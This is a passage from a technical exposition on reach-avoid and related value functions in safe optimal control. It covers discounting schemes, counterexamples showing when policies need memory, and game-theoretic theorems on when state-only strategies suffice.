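In the two-state example, the table with 7 in both states satisfies the equation, although no target margin exceeds 1. This is possible because the 7 in each state comes from the 7 in the other. The problem is worse in a state that the system can never leave, where the equation becomes w(s) = max{ r(s), w(s) }, which holds for any w(s) ≥ r(s). Such a state can have a positive entry even if its target margin is −1.

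Every solution of the equation is at least the true value v. Let w be any solution, and take any action sequence from s. By the equation, w(s) is at least r(s) and at least the value of w at every next state. So w can't rise along the trajectory, and w(s) ≥ w(sₜ) ≥ r(sₜ) for all t. This holds for every sequence, so w(s) ≥ v(s). Since v itself satisfies the equation, it is the least solution.

The same is true of reach-avoid. If a sequence reaches the goal at time T with payoff c, the reach-avoid equation gives w(sT) ≥ min{ q(sT), r(sT) } ≥ c. One step earlier, w is at least the smaller of the safety margin there and w(sT), and both are at least c. Repeating this step back to the start gives w(s) ≥ c.

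So in a table that solves the reach equation, an entry of zero or less proves that no sequence reaches the goal, but a positive entry does not prove that the goal can be reached. For staying safe, the positive entries were the reliable ones. For reach-avoid, a positive entry guarantees that a greedy policy for w either brings the system to the goal safely or keeps it safe forever, because the value doesn't fall before arrival and never exceeds the safety margin. In a finite system, the greatest solution is the value of this easier task. On the icy road, it gives cell 2 the value 3, which the cart gets by staying there and never delivering anything.

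To find the true value, a computation should start from below, with min{ q, r }. The table of deadlines starts this way, and each later row comes from substituting the previous row into the right-hand side of the equation. Because loops can be cut from a path, the rows stop changing after at most N − 1 updates in a system with N states. If we stop early, the entries may be too low but never too high, so wherever an entry is positive, the true value is positive too.

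Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, show a wrong solution on a line. Leaving out the disturbance in their example, the system is

xₜ₊₁ = 1.01xₜ + 0.01uₜ, with uₜ between −1 and 1.

The goal is x < −1 and the safe region is x > −2. The margins are r = −(x + 1) and q = x + 2, cut off at −10 and 10. Pushing left as hard as possible gives xₜ₊₁ − 1 = 1.01(xₜ − 1). So from any x below 1 the system moves left and eventually arrives, from x = 1 it can at best stand still, and from beyond 1 it drifts away to the right. The task is possible exactly for −2 < x < 1. (With a disturbance of up to 0.5 acting against the controller, Li and colleagues find that the upper limit is 0.5.)

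The true value is about 0.5 between −1.5 and 1, because the system can get to −1.5 or very near it, and both margins are 0.5 there. At x = 1 the value drops to −2. But if we set the value to 0.5 for every x ≥ 1 and change nothing else, the Bellman equation still holds, because every next state from such an x is also at 1 or beyond and has the same value. The altered values are then positive for all x ≥ 1, even though the system can never reach the goal from there.

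### A discount that errs on the cautious side

As with staying safe, a discount factor can rule out the wrong solutions. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, use the opposite sign convention, in which negative values mean success. With the signs converted, their discounted equation is

w(s) = (1 − γ) min{ q(s), r(s) } + γ min{ q(s), max{ r(s), max over a of w(f(s, a)) } }.

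They interpret 1 − γ as the probability that the run ends at the current step, in which case only the current margins count. Changing every entry of a table by at most δ changes the right-hand side by at most γδ. The update is therefore a contraction, so the solution is unique.

Putting v into the right-hand side gives (1 − γ) min{ q, r } + γv, which is at most v because stopping at once is one of the options included in v. The discounted solution is therefore never above the exact value, whereas the discounted solution for staying safe is never below it. Hsu and colleagues also prove that increasing γ never removes a state from the set of states with successful values. As γ tends to 1, this set grows toward the exact set, under mild conditions on the shape of v at the boundary.

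Discounting can be very conservative. Suppose a safe corridor with target margin −1 leads to a goal with target margin 1, and all safety margins are at least 1. The true value is 1 along the entire corridor, but the discounted value k steps from the goal is 2γᵏ − 1. This is positive only up to 6 steps away with γ = 0.9, and up to 68 with γ = 0.99.

Discounting breaks ties in favour of progress because the value is higher closer to the goal. If the discounted value is positive at a given start, its greedy policy succeeds from there. Where the value is negative, the greedy policy can fail even though the task is possible. Suppose the system can either enter the corridor 8 steps from the goal or go to a safe dead end with target margin −0.1. With γ = 0.9, entering the corridor has a value of about −0.14, so the greedy policy chooses the dead end.

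Hsu and colleagues found that when they started training a neural network with γ close to 1, such as 0.99, it converged extremely slowly and did not learn the value function well. Raising γ gradually during training avoids this, but requires solving a series of equations instead of one.

### A discount that keeps the exact set

Li and colleagues discount the margins themselves. The payoff of a trajectory becomes

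max over t of min{ γᵗ r(sₜ), min over i ≤ t of γⁱ q(sᵢ) },

and the Bellman equation becomes

w(s) = min{ q(s), max{ r(s), γ max over a of w(f(s, a)) } }.

Multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign, so for every γ between 0 and 1, the discounted value is positive exactly where the task is possible. The update is again a contraction, so the solution is unique. In the example on the line, the wrong table no longer solves the equation. If the value were 0.5 for all x ≥ 1, the right-hand side would be 0.5γ there, and the only value that satisfies the equation is 0.

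At x = 0 on the same line, the system needs 70 steps to enter the goal, and the true value is 0.5. Calculating both discounted values there gives:

| γ | Hsu and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.90 | 0.00005 |
| 0.99 | −0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

With the discount used by Hsu and colleagues, x = 0 counts as a failure until γ is well above 0.99. With the discount used by Li and colleagues, it always counts as a success, but at γ = 0.9 the margin is so thin that a small numerical error could erase it. Li and colleagues make the same point about values of γ near zero. The set is exact in theory, but in practice states that reach the goal late can get a computed value of zero or less, which makes the estimated set too small.

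A smaller γ can also make the value easier for a neural network to represent, because the true value jumps from 0.5 to −2 at x = 1. Li and colleagues prove that their discounted value changes at most in proportion to the change in the state if γ times the corresponding rate for the dynamics is less than 1. On the line that rate is 1.01, so the condition holds when γ is below about 0.99. The discounted value then falls smoothly to 0 as x approaches 1 and stays at 0 beyond that point.

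With discounting, waiting also lowers the payoff. In the two-state example, the goal has value 1 and state 0 has value γ, so the greedy policy goes to the goal at once. The greedy policy for this discounted value reaches the goal safely from every starting state where that is possible. With the policy fixed, the discounted equation still has only one solution, so the policy's discounted payoff equals w(s). If that payoff is positive, the system must reach the goal safely in finite time.

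This greedy policy may achieve a smaller margin than the best available. Suppose one goal with margin 1 is one step away and another with margin 2 is ten steps away, with ample safety margins on both routes. The true value is 2, but with γ = 0.9 the nearer goal is worth 0.9 and the farther one about 0.70. Li and colleagues regard the preference for speed as a benefit, and prove that if a fast and a slow policy are equally good at one γ, the slow one is worse once γ is small enough.

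The same weighting works in continuous time. Li, Gong and Herbert (2026), in *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability*, replace γᵗ with an exponential decay and show that every positive decay rate gives the exact set. Their proof depends on defining the goal and the safe region by strict inequalities. For example, on the line above, the discounted value is 0 at every x ≥ 1, so counting zero as success would include all of these states. El-Hajj and colleagues use exponential weights for the reach task alone and contrast them with an earlier discounted formulation that made the update a contraction but only approximated the original set.

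## Counterexamples: tasks in which a policy needs memory

State-only policies match action sequences on the avoid, reach and reach-avoid tasks, but they can do worse when a task combines two objectives. In reach-reach, a state-only policy may fail from a starting state where a sequence succeeds. In reach-always-avoid, each starting state has a state-only policy that matches the best sequence, but two starting states may require different actions in the same later state.

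### Two goals at the ends of a corridor

A cart can move left or right in a corridor of three cells, with a wall at each end that stops it. Let r₁ be 1 in cell 1 and −1 elsewhere, and let r₂ be 1 in cell 3 and −1 elsewhere. From cell 2, the action sequence "left, right, right" takes the cart through cells 1, 2 and 3, so its reach-reach payoff is 1.

A state-only policy has only one action for cell 2. If that action is "left", the cart goes left again whenever it returns to cell 2, so it never gets to cell 3. If the action is "right", it never gets to cell 1. The payoff is −1 in both cases, so v = 1 and V = −1 in cell 2. Sharpless and colleagues illustrate the need for memory with an example of the same kind. (A rule that tossed a coin in cell 2 would visit both goals with probability one, but the policies considered here choose a fixed action.)

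Neither of the earlier loop arguments works here. The cart's trip from cell 2 to cell 1 and back is a loop. Cutting it out makes the cart miss the goal in cell 1, and repeating it forever makes the cart miss the goal in cell 3.

State-only policies do better from the ends of the corridor. Going right everywhere visits both goals from cell 1, and going left everywhere visits both from cell 3. But these policies take different actions in cell 2, so no single state-only policy is optimal from both ends.

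### A junction after the goal

For reach-always-avoid, consider a system with four states. Let A(s) be the avoid value of s.

| State | r | q | Possible next states | A | v for reach-always-avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 1 | M | 1 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 1 | C or D | 1 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | T | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | D | 1 | 0 |

T is the target, and C is a shortcut back to T that has a thin safety margin. Starting from T, the best sequence goes through M to D and earns 1, because the system has already been at the target and can avoid C. Starting from M, the system must pass through C to reach the target, so the best payoff is 0.3.

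Only M offers a choice of actions, so there are just two state-only policies. Going to D earns 1 starting from T but 0 starting from M. Going to C earns 0.3 from both, so neither policy earns 1 from T and 0.3 from M. Sharpless and colleagues describe a robot with the same problem. It would cross a traffic cone to reach its target if it had to, but it can't tell from its current location whether it has already reached the target.

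In any reach-always-avoid task, however, each start has some state-only policy that does as well as the best action sequence from that start. Given any sequence, let τ be the time at which it attains its best target margin. We cut out the loops before τ, as in the reach-avoid proof, then repeat the first remaining loop forever, as in the avoid proof. That loop closes after τ, so the system still visits the target, and it enters no new states. Therefore V(s) = v(s) for every s, even when no single state-only policy is optimal from every start.

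Even this failure concerns the size of the margin and not success itself. Suppose we require only that both margins reach some level c. Call a state viable if the system can keep q at c or above from there forever, and call it a target if r is at least c. The following state-only policy succeeds from every start where success is possible:

- In a viable target, move to any viable state.
- In any other viable state, take the first step of a shortest path through viable states to a viable target. If there is no such path, move to any viable state.

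The system never leaves the viable states, and it reaches a target in finitely many steps if a path exists. In the example, this policy goes from M to D when c = 1 and from M to C when c = 0.3. A policy that is optimal from every start would have to make both moves.

### Recording the best and worst margins so far

Sharpless and colleagues solve both problems by letting the policy see two recorded numbers as well as the state. For reach-always-avoid, these are the best target margin so far, y, and the worst safety margin so far, z. They begin at y₀ = r(s₀) and z₀ = q(s₀) and change by

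yₜ₊₁ = max{ yₜ, r(sₜ₊₁) } and zₜ₊₁ = min{ zₜ, q(sₜ₊₁) }.

For reach-reach, y and z are the best margins so far for the two goals. Theorem 3 of their paper compares three values at each start of a finite deterministic system:

best state-only policy ≤ best policy that sees (s, y, z) = best action sequence.

The inequality holds because a policy that sees y and z can ignore them. The paper's sentence after the theorem describes the inequality the wrong way round, but the formula is correct. The equality means that recording anything about the past beyond y and z cannot raise the payoff. In the corridor, the inequality is strict. For reach-always-avoid, the loop argument shows that the two sides are equal at each single start, so the benefit of memory there is that one policy can attain v(s) from all starts.

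The record is small because y and z each take at most N values in a system with N states, so the enlarged system has at most N³ states. Replaying the best list would instead require storing the starting state and a step counter.

### Computing the value from simpler tasks

We can find the reach-always-avoid value without solving the enlarged system. Theorem 1 of Sharpless and colleagues reduces it to an avoid task followed by a reach-avoid task. We first compute A, then replace the target margin by

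r′(s) = min{ r(s), A(s) },

and finally solve the reach-avoid task with r′ and q. Its value is the reach-always-avoid value of the original problem.

To see why, fix an action sequence and a time τ at which we count the visit to the goal. The result is the smallest of the target margin at τ, the worst safety margin up to τ, and the worst safety margin from τ on. Only the last of these depends on the actions after τ, and the best choice of those actions makes it A(sτ). What remains is

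max over τ of min{ r(sτ), A(sτ), min over i ≤ τ of q(sᵢ) },

which is the reach-avoid payoff with r′. The Bellman equation is therefore the reach-avoid equation with r′ in place of r.

On the icy road, this correction means that arriving on the slope no longer counts as success. Cell 4 has a target margin of 1, but its avoid value is −1, so r′ = −1. The cart can deliver from cells 1 to 4, where the reach-avoid value was 1, but it cannot do so without ending up in the ditch, so the reach-always-avoid value is −1 everywhere.

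Although the new task has the right value, an optimal policy for the new task may not be optimal for the original one. In the four-state example, r′ equals r, and an optimal reach-avoid policy must go from M to C. Starting from T, this policy gets a payoff of 1 immediately, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the payoff in the new task. But the system then goes through C, so the reach-always-avoid payoff is only 0.3.

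For a fixed trajectory, the combined payoff is the smaller of the reach and avoid payoffs. But the combined value can be lower than both the reach value and the avoid value, because the best trajectory for reaching may differ from the best one for staying safe. In M, both separate values are 1, while the combined value is 0.3. Sharpless and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to hit a piñata that a friend is holding. From some positions, the person can hit the piñata or avoid hitting the friend, but not both.

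Theorem 2 handles reach-reach in a similar way. Let R₁(s) and R₂(s) be the values of reaching each goal separately. The reach-reach value is the value of a single reach task with target margin

r′(s) = max{ min{ r₁(s), R₂(s) }, min{ r₂(s), R₁(s) } }.

Reaching one goal counts only to the extent that the other is still reachable. In the corridor, R₁ and R₂ are 1 everywhere, so r′ is 1 at both ends and −1 in the middle, and the reach-reach value is 1 in all three cells. Sharpless and colleagues contrast this with a boat upstream of two islands that lie side by side in a river. The boat can reach either island, so R₁ and R₂ are both positive at the start. But the current is too strong for it to cross from one island to the other, so r′ is negative at both islands.

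The same idea works for longer lists of goals. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) considers targets that the system must reach in a given order, with constraints that can change after each one. It computes the value by working backward from the last target, provided that the constraints don't become stricter after the system reaches a target. Otherwise, reaching a target too early could do harm. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (2026) also treats two-objective tasks in systems with an opponent.

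### When to switch policies

Lemma 5 of Sharpless and colleagues constructs a policy that attains the reach-always-avoid value from every start. It combines two state-only policies: π, which is optimal for the reach-avoid task with r′, and θ, which is optimal for staying safe. Suppose the system is in s with records y and z. If it follows θ from now on, its final payoff will be at least

g = min{ y, z, A(s) }.

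We call g the guarantee. At each step, the combined policy computes what the guarantee would be after the move π chooses. It makes that move if the guarantee would not fall, and otherwise follows θ.

In the four-state example, π goes from M to C and θ goes from M to D. The table shows the decisions from two starting states.

| Start | Current state | y | z | A | Guarantee now | Guarantee after π's move | Decision |
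|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | π, to M |
| T | M | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | θ, to D |
| M | M | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | π, to C |
| M | C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | π, to T |
| M | T | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | π, to M |
| M | M | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | π, to C |

From T, the system achieves a value of 1. From M, it keeps circling through C and T and achieves 0.3. Going through C again does not lower this value, because z has already dropped to 0.3.

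The proof has three steps.

1. The guarantee never falls. This is true by construction when the policy follows π. When it follows θ, min{ z, A(s) } stays the same because θ is optimal for staying safe, and y cannot fall.
2. Consider the trajectory that π would produce on its own. Along it, y never falls and min{ z, A(s) } never rises. The guarantee is the smaller of these two quantities. If it drops at some step, the quantity that never rises must have become the smaller one, so the guarantee cannot exceed its earlier level again. The combined policy therefore leaves π exactly when the guarantee has peaked. If the guarantee never drops, the policy never leaves π and still attains the peak.
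3. The peak is at least v(s₀), the value at the start. When π attains its reach-avoid payoff, r′, and hence both r and A, are at least v(s₀), and so is the worst safety margin so far.

The final payoff is at least the peak and cannot exceed v(s₀), so it equals v(s₀).

For reach-reach, Lemma 10 uses a different rule. The policy first pursues the combined target r′. Once y or z is at least the reach-reach value of the current state, the policy heads for the goal with the lower recorded margin. In the corridor, the cart might first go left from cell 2. In cell 1, y rises to 1, which equals the reach-reach value, so the cart then heads for cell 3.

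Such comparisons are sensitive to errors in the values. If a computed table had 1.01 instead of 1 in every cell of the corridor, y and z would never reach the threshold. With a state-only policy, the cart would then pursue r′ forever and, starting from cell 2, visit only one goal.

### Total budgets

A budget limits the total cost along a trajectory rather than the cost at its worst moment. This example uses the system with T, M, C and D again, but replaces the safety margins with a fuel cost of one unit for each visit to C. The task is to visit T while using at most one unit of fuel in total, including any used after visiting T.

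From M, a sequence can go through C and T, return to M and then go to D. It visits C once and succeeds. A state-only policy that goes from M to C keeps returning to C and exceeds the budget, while one that goes from M to D never visits T. State-only policies therefore fail even from this single start. One of them was good enough when C only had a small safety margin, because repeating the loop didn't lower the worst margin any further, but here each repeat increases the sum that the budget limits.

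Here the policy only needs to remember the amount spent, b. In M, it goes to C if b = 0 and to D if b = 1. In general, we can treat the pair (s, b) as the state of an enlarged system. If costs are whole numbers and the budget is B, then B + 1 − b is positive exactly when b ≤ B, so it serves as a safety margin. The task becomes reach-always-avoid on the enlarged system, and the earlier results apply. To keep that system finite, we can treat all amounts above B as the same.

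If spending counts only until arrival, we can cut out loops as in the reach-avoid task, so for each start some state-only policy matches the best sequence. But a single state-only policy may not be optimal from every start. Suppose the budget is five units and a junction offers two routes. The first uses four units and leads to a goal with margin 2, and the second uses one unit and leads to a goal with margin 1. A cart that starts at the junction should take the first route. A cart that spent three units reaching the junction has only two left, so it can take only the second.

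Tracking total spending can take much more memory than tracking the best or worst margin so far. Suppose a driver passes n junctions in a row and at each one chooses between a free route and a toll road. If the tolls are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, the amount spent can take 2ⁿ different values, whereas the best or worst margin so far can never take more values than there are states.

Some limits depend on both a running total and a running extreme. *On Control of Drawdown* (Hsieh, 2026) studies investors who must limit their drawdown, the percentage by which their wealth has fallen below its peak to date. Suppose the limit is 20% and an investor now has 90. If the peak was also 90, the investor can lose 18. If the peak was 110, wealth must stay at or above 88, so the investor can lose only 2. Which trades are safe therefore depends on the peak as well as on current wealth.

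Current wealth and its recorded peak together determine which trades respect the drawdown limit. Hsieh proves that a trade respects the limit under every possible return exactly when its worst-case loss, including trading costs, is no larger than the gap between current wealth and the lowest permitted wealth. Returns are random in this model, so its policies react to information that a fixed list of trades could not use. If returns in different periods are independent, solving a Bellman equation with one state variable gives the highest expected final wealth among all safe policies, including those that use the entire history of returns.

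### Tasks in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* is a language for describing tasks like these. F p means that p holds at some time, G p means that p holds at all times, and p U r means that p holds until r does. A *robustness score* turns each formula into a payoff by replacing "and" with a minimum, "or" with a maximum, F with a maximum over time, and G with a minimum over time. With ∧ for "and", reach-always-avoid is F r ∧ G q, and reach-reach is F r₁ ∧ F r₂.

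A common way to add memory is to combine the system's state with the state of an automaton that tracks which parts of the formula the trajectory has completed. In *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, Sharpless and colleagues instead break the value of a formula into a graph of simpler values, connected by Bellman equations. Theorems 1 and 2 give small examples of such graphs.

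So and colleagues construct policies to go with these values. Their main building block is a formula q U φ, where φ may itself describe a task that lies in the future. They replace φ by its value, which is a number for each state, and solve the resulting reach-avoid task. The policy for q U φ follows the reach-avoid policy until it attains the best payoff, then switches to a policy for φ. Reach-always-avoid has this form, because it is equivalent to q U (r ∧ G q). Reach-reach can be rewritten as

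F( (r₁ ∧ F r₂) ∨ (r₂ ∧ F r₁) ),

where ∨ means "or". This is Theorem 2 in the form of a formula, since the system must arrive at one goal at a time when it can still go on to the other.

The switch can require very little memory. Either of their two reach-avoid policies can come before the switch. The one with a timer must store the countdown or the worst safety margin so far, but the state-only one needs just one added bit, which records whether the switch has happened. This one-bit policy switches when it reaches a state where waiting cannot improve the payoff. In the four-state example, if it starts in T, it switches immediately and goes through M to D. If it starts in M, it goes through C to T, switches there, and then goes to D. It earns 1 and 0.3 respectively, as required.

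Recurring tasks require the policy to keep switching between goals. Suppose the cart in the corridor must visit both ends repeatedly, written G(F r₁ ∧ F r₂). A state-only policy now fails from every cell, because the cart must sometimes leave cell 2 to the left and sometimes to the right. In the method of So and colleagues, the system pursues the goals in a fixed order and starts again after the last one. In the corridor, the policy needs to record only which end comes next.

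The paper's construction covers only part of temporal logic. It handles conjunctions of several basic tasks (staying safe, reaching a goal under a constraint, and doing so again and again), but only after rewriting them as nested "until" formulas. It has no general rule for combining two arbitrary formulas with "and". The paper also gives an example that cannot be rewritten in the required form: at all times, either p₁ holds, or p₂ will hold at some later time with p₃ after it.

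### Optimality after any history

Sharpless and colleagues require a policy to be optimal from every start, but So and colleagues set a stronger requirement. They call a policy *optimal over histories* if, after any finite path, including one the policy would never have taken, it achieves the best payoff still possible for the whole trajectory.

The difference matters when another controller runs the system part of the time. The filters that So and colleagues build from their values intervene only when the other controller's next action would make the task impossible. In one of their grid worlds, two agents had to collect equipment and a key, and then keep visiting a wood store and a saw while staying exactly two units apart. The first agent's own controller was designed only to get coffee. With a filter for the full task, the pair still completed it, but with a filter for safety alone, they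 deadlocked.

For reach-always-avoid, the two recorded margins are enough to meet the stronger requirement. Suppose the system is now in s with records y and z. The best final payoff is

min{ z, max{ min{ y, A(s) }, v(s) } }.

The system can rely on the best target margin it already has and stay safe from now on, which gives min{ y, A(s) }, or it can visit the target again, which gives v(s). In both cases, the payoff cannot exceed the worst safety margin so far. The policy from Lemma 5 attains the larger of these two values, subject to that limit. If another visit would improve on the guarantee, the policy follows the path that π takes to the target, which never lowers the guarantee. Otherwise, the guarantee is already the best possible payoff, and the policy keeps it from falling.

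One bit of memory is not enough if an operator can override the policy. Suppose that T in the four-state example instead has a safety margin of 2 and also leads to a resting place Y with r = q = 2. The best plan from T is now to move to Y and earn 2, so the one-bit policy doesn't switch in T. If an operator overrides it and sends the system to M, going to D would earn 1, because the system has already been at the target. But the bit has the same value as if the system had started in M, in which case the best choice is C. The policy therefore goes to C and earns only 0.3.

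This example contradicts the claim by So and colleagues, stated without proof, that their one-bit policy is optimal over histories. The policy is still optimal from every start. Their other policy uses the full history to recalculate when the best payoff is attained. After the override, that time is the visit to T, so the policy goes to D and earns 1.

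## General theorems on when memory is unnecessary

The loop arguments and counterexamples dealt with one payoff at a time. Computer scientists who study games on graphs have found conditions on the payoff that determine whether memory is unnecessary in all finite systems. Gimbert and Zielonka (2005) proved the central theorem in *Games where you can play optimally without any memory*.

We treat the system as a graph whose vertices are the states, with an edge from s to f(s, a) for each action a in state s. We label each edge with the margins of the state it leaves. An infinite path produces a sequence of labels, and the payoff depends only on this sequence. An action sequence can follow any path from its starting state, while a state-only policy must take the same edge each time it visits a state. We can then ask which payoffs guarantee that, on every graph, some state-only policy does as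 well as any path.

### Two conditions on the payoff

A payoff is *monotone* if the past never reverses the order of two continuations. Gimbert and Zielonka's example of a payoff that is not monotone is the highest value that the running average of the labels ever reaches. Compare the continuations 2, 0, 0, 0, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, …. After four zeros, the second is better, because the average approaches 1 with it but reaches at most 2/5 with the first. After four ones, the first is better, because the average reaches 6/5 with it but stays at 1 with the second.

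A payoff is *selective* if alternating between different loops is never better than repeating one kind of loop or leaving for good. Suppose a path has payoff 1 if the labels 0 and 1 both occur infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. This payoff is monotone because it does not depend on any finite prefix of the path. But if a state has one loop labelled 0 and another labelled 1, alternating between them gives 1 and repeating either one gives 0, so the payoff is not selective.

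The formal definitions compare sets of continuations. Let K be a set of finite label lists that a finite automaton can recognise. We write K* for all lists made by joining finitely many lists from K end to end, and [K] for the infinite sequences whose finite beginnings are all beginnings of lists in K. For two sets X and Y of infinite sequences, X ⊑ Y means that every sequence in X has one in Y that is at least as good. X ⊏ Y means that some sequence in Y is better than every sequence in X. The two conditions are:

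- Monotone: if [xK₁] ⊏ [xK₂] for some finite past x, then [yK₁] ⊑ [yK₂] for every finite past y.
- Selective: [x(K₁ ∪ K₂)*K₃] ⊑ [xK₁*] ∪ [xK₂*] ∪ [xK₃] for every finite past x.

Both conditions must hold for all choices of K₁, K₂ and K₃. On the left side of the second condition, a path may mix loops from K₁ and K₂ in any order before it leaves through K₃. On the right side, it must follow only loops from K₁, follow only loops from K₂, or leave through K₃ immediately.

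### What the theorem covers

Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem is about games between a controller and an opponent. Each state belongs to one of the players, who chooses the edge there. The controller ranks sequences by ⊑, and the opponent ranks them by its inverse. They proved that both players have state-only strategies that are optimal from every start in every finite graph if and only if ⊑ and its inverse are both monotone and selective.

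In *Games Where You Can Play Optimally with Arena-Independent Finite Memory*, Bouyer, Le Roux and colleagues (2020) prove a version for a controller without an opponent, which places no condition on the inverse relation. Every finite graph has a state-only policy that is optimal from every start if and only if ⊑ is monotone and selective.

Deleting edges shows why these conditions are enough. Suppose a state t has several outgoing edges. We split them into two groups and form two smaller graphs, each of which keeps only one group at t. A path from s through t consists of a past x, then loops at t that each belong to one of the smaller graphs, and perhaps a final stretch that never returns to t. By selectivity, some path from s that stays within one of the smaller graphs is at least as good. We can therefore delete one group of edges without lowering the value at s. Repeating this until every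 state has one outgoing edge leaves a state-only policy that is optimal from s.

So far the argument has used only selectivity, so the group to delete may depend on the start. If the payoff is also monotone, the same group is at least as good after every past, so one deletion is right for all starts. Bouyer and colleagues show that both conditions are also necessary. Selectivity is needed even for a policy that is optimal from one given start, while their proof that monotony is needed uses a policy that is optimal from two starts at once. For a single controller on finite graphs, selectivity is thus equivalent to matching from each start separately, and adding monotony gives matching from all starts with one policy.

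The theorem covers all finite graphs, so a payoff that violates one of its conditions requires memory in some graph, but perhaps not in the one being studied. For example, the reach-always-avoid payoff is not monotone, but on the icy road, going right in every cell achieves its best value, −1, from every starting cell.

### Checking the five tasks

Avoid, reach and reach-avoid are monotone because the payoff after a past x is a nondecreasing function of the continuation's own payoff p. For avoid, the payoff is the smaller of p and the worst safety margin in x. For reach, it is the larger of p and the best target margin in x. For reach-avoid, each label in the past replaces p by min{ q, max{ r, p } }, where q is the label's safety margin and r is its target margin. If one continuation has a higher payoff than another, adding the same past to both therefore cannot make it the worse choice.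 The Bellman equations for these tasks rely on the same property.

Selectivity follows from the loop arguments. Take any path that mixes loops. For avoid, we repeat the first loop it completes. For reach and reach-avoid, we follow x directly with the loop or final stretch in which the path attains its payoff. If the path attains its payoff within x, we can repeat any loop it completes. A path that completes no loop already belongs to the right-hand side.

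Reach-always-avoid is not monotone, as the example with T, M, C and D shows. Let a be the label of T (r = 1, q = 1), b the label shared by M and D (r = 0, q = 1), and c the label of C (r = 0, q = 0.3). Let K₁ = {bca}* and K₂ = {b}*. Then [K₁] contains only bcabca…, the path from M that keeps going through C, and [K₂] contains only bbb…, the path from M to D. Going through C earns 0.3 from both T and M, while going to D earns 1 from T but 0 from M. Therefore [aK₁] ⊏ [aK₂]. Monotony would then require [K₁] ⊑ [K₂], but with the empty past K₁ earns 0.3 and K₂ earns 0.

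The payoff is selective, however. If a path attains its best target margin in some loop, we repeat that loop after x. The new path visits the same target and no state with a lower safety margin. If the path attains its best target margin in the final stretch, we go directly from x to that stretch. If it attains it in x, we can repeat any completed loop after x.

The pass-or-fail version, in which both margins need only reach a fixed level, is also monotone. Suppose that after x every continuation in K₁ fails and some w in K₂ succeeds, while after y some w′ in K₁ succeeds. Then x, y, w and w′ are all safe. Since xw′ fails, w′ contains no target, so y must contain one. Therefore yw also succeeds. This agrees with the earlier finding that one state-only policy succeeds wherever success is possible.

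For reach-reach, we label the corridor's cells g, e and h from left to right, where g and h are the two goals. Let x be empty, K₁ = {eg}, K₂ = {eh}, and let K₃ contain only the empty list. The left-hand side of the selectivity condition contains egehegeh…, with payoff 1. The right-hand side contains only egeg… and eheh…, both with payoff −1, so the condition fails. Monotony also fails, because eheh… is better than egeg… after g but worse after h. Bouyer and colleagues find the same two failures for the pass-or-fail version.

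| Task | Monotone | Selective | State-only policies on finite graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | yes | yes | one is optimal from every start |
| Reach | yes | yes | one is optimal from every start |
| Reach-avoid | yes | yes | one is optimal from every start |
| Reach-always-avoid | no | yes | each start has an optimal one |
| Reach-reach | no | no | a start may have none |

### Labels on states instead of edges

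Gimbert and Zielonka label edges, but a safety margin belongs to a state. Copying each state's label onto its outgoing edges, as we did above, produces only graphs in which all edges leaving a state have the same label. If memory is unnecessary in all edge-labelled graphs, it is unnecessary in these graphs too. But a proof that memory is necessary in some edge-labelled graph may not apply to them, because that graph may have differently labelled edges leaving the same state.

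*Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (Berthon and Le Roux, 2026) shows that putting labels on states instead of edges can remove the need for memory. Suppose the task is to eventually alternate between the labels a and b forever. If the labels are on edges, every state-only policy fails on a graph with a single state and two loops, one labelled a and the other b, because the policy must repeat the same loop. If the labels are on states, the policy can use the current state's label to choose the next one. Berthon and Le Roux prove that state-only policies suffice for this task in every state-labelled graph, even though the payoff is not selective.

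Berthon and Le Roux's general theorem uses parity conditions to identify which *prefix-independent* tasks need no memory. A task is prefix-independent if adding or removing a finite beginning of a path never affects success. A parity condition assigns each label a whole number, its priority, and a path succeeds if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Earlier work by Colcombet, Niwiński and Kopczyński showed that, when labels are on edges, the prefix-independent tasks that need no memory are exactly those equivalent to a parity condition. Berthon and Le Roux prove that, when labels are on states and come from a finite set, the prefix-independent tasks that need no memory are exactly the parity conditions on pairs of consecutive labels. For example, the alternation task, in which a path succeeds if the labels a and b eventually alternate forever, can be expressed by giving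 priority 0 to the pairs ab and ba and priority 1 to aa and bb.

None of the five tasks here is prefix-independent, since one early visit to a ditch or a goal can decide the payoff. The theorem therefore does not classify them, but it gives a reason not to conclude from a failure of selectivity alone that a task about states needs memory. For reach-reach and reach-always-avoid, that conclusion holds because the corridor and the system with T, M, C and D are themselves state-labelled graphs. For graded payoffs in general, Berthon and Le Roux leave open whether monotony and selectivity, restated for pairs of labels, give the right condition on finite state-labelled graphs.

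### From one player to two

Gimbert and Zielonka draw a corollary that they consider more useful in practice than the theorem. Suppose the controller has optimal state-only strategies in every finite graph where it makes all the choices, and the opponent has them in every finite graph where the opponent makes all the choices. Then both have them in every finite two-player game. Having such strategies in the one-player graphs implies that ⊑ and its inverse are monotone and selective, which by the theorem is sufficient for two-player games.

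When the objective is the long-run average reward on a finite graph, a controller playing alone should go to the simple cycle with the highest average and stay on it, and an opponent playing alone should do the same with the lowest-average cycle. Neither needs memory, so the corollary gives state-only strategies for the game between them without any analysis of how they interact.

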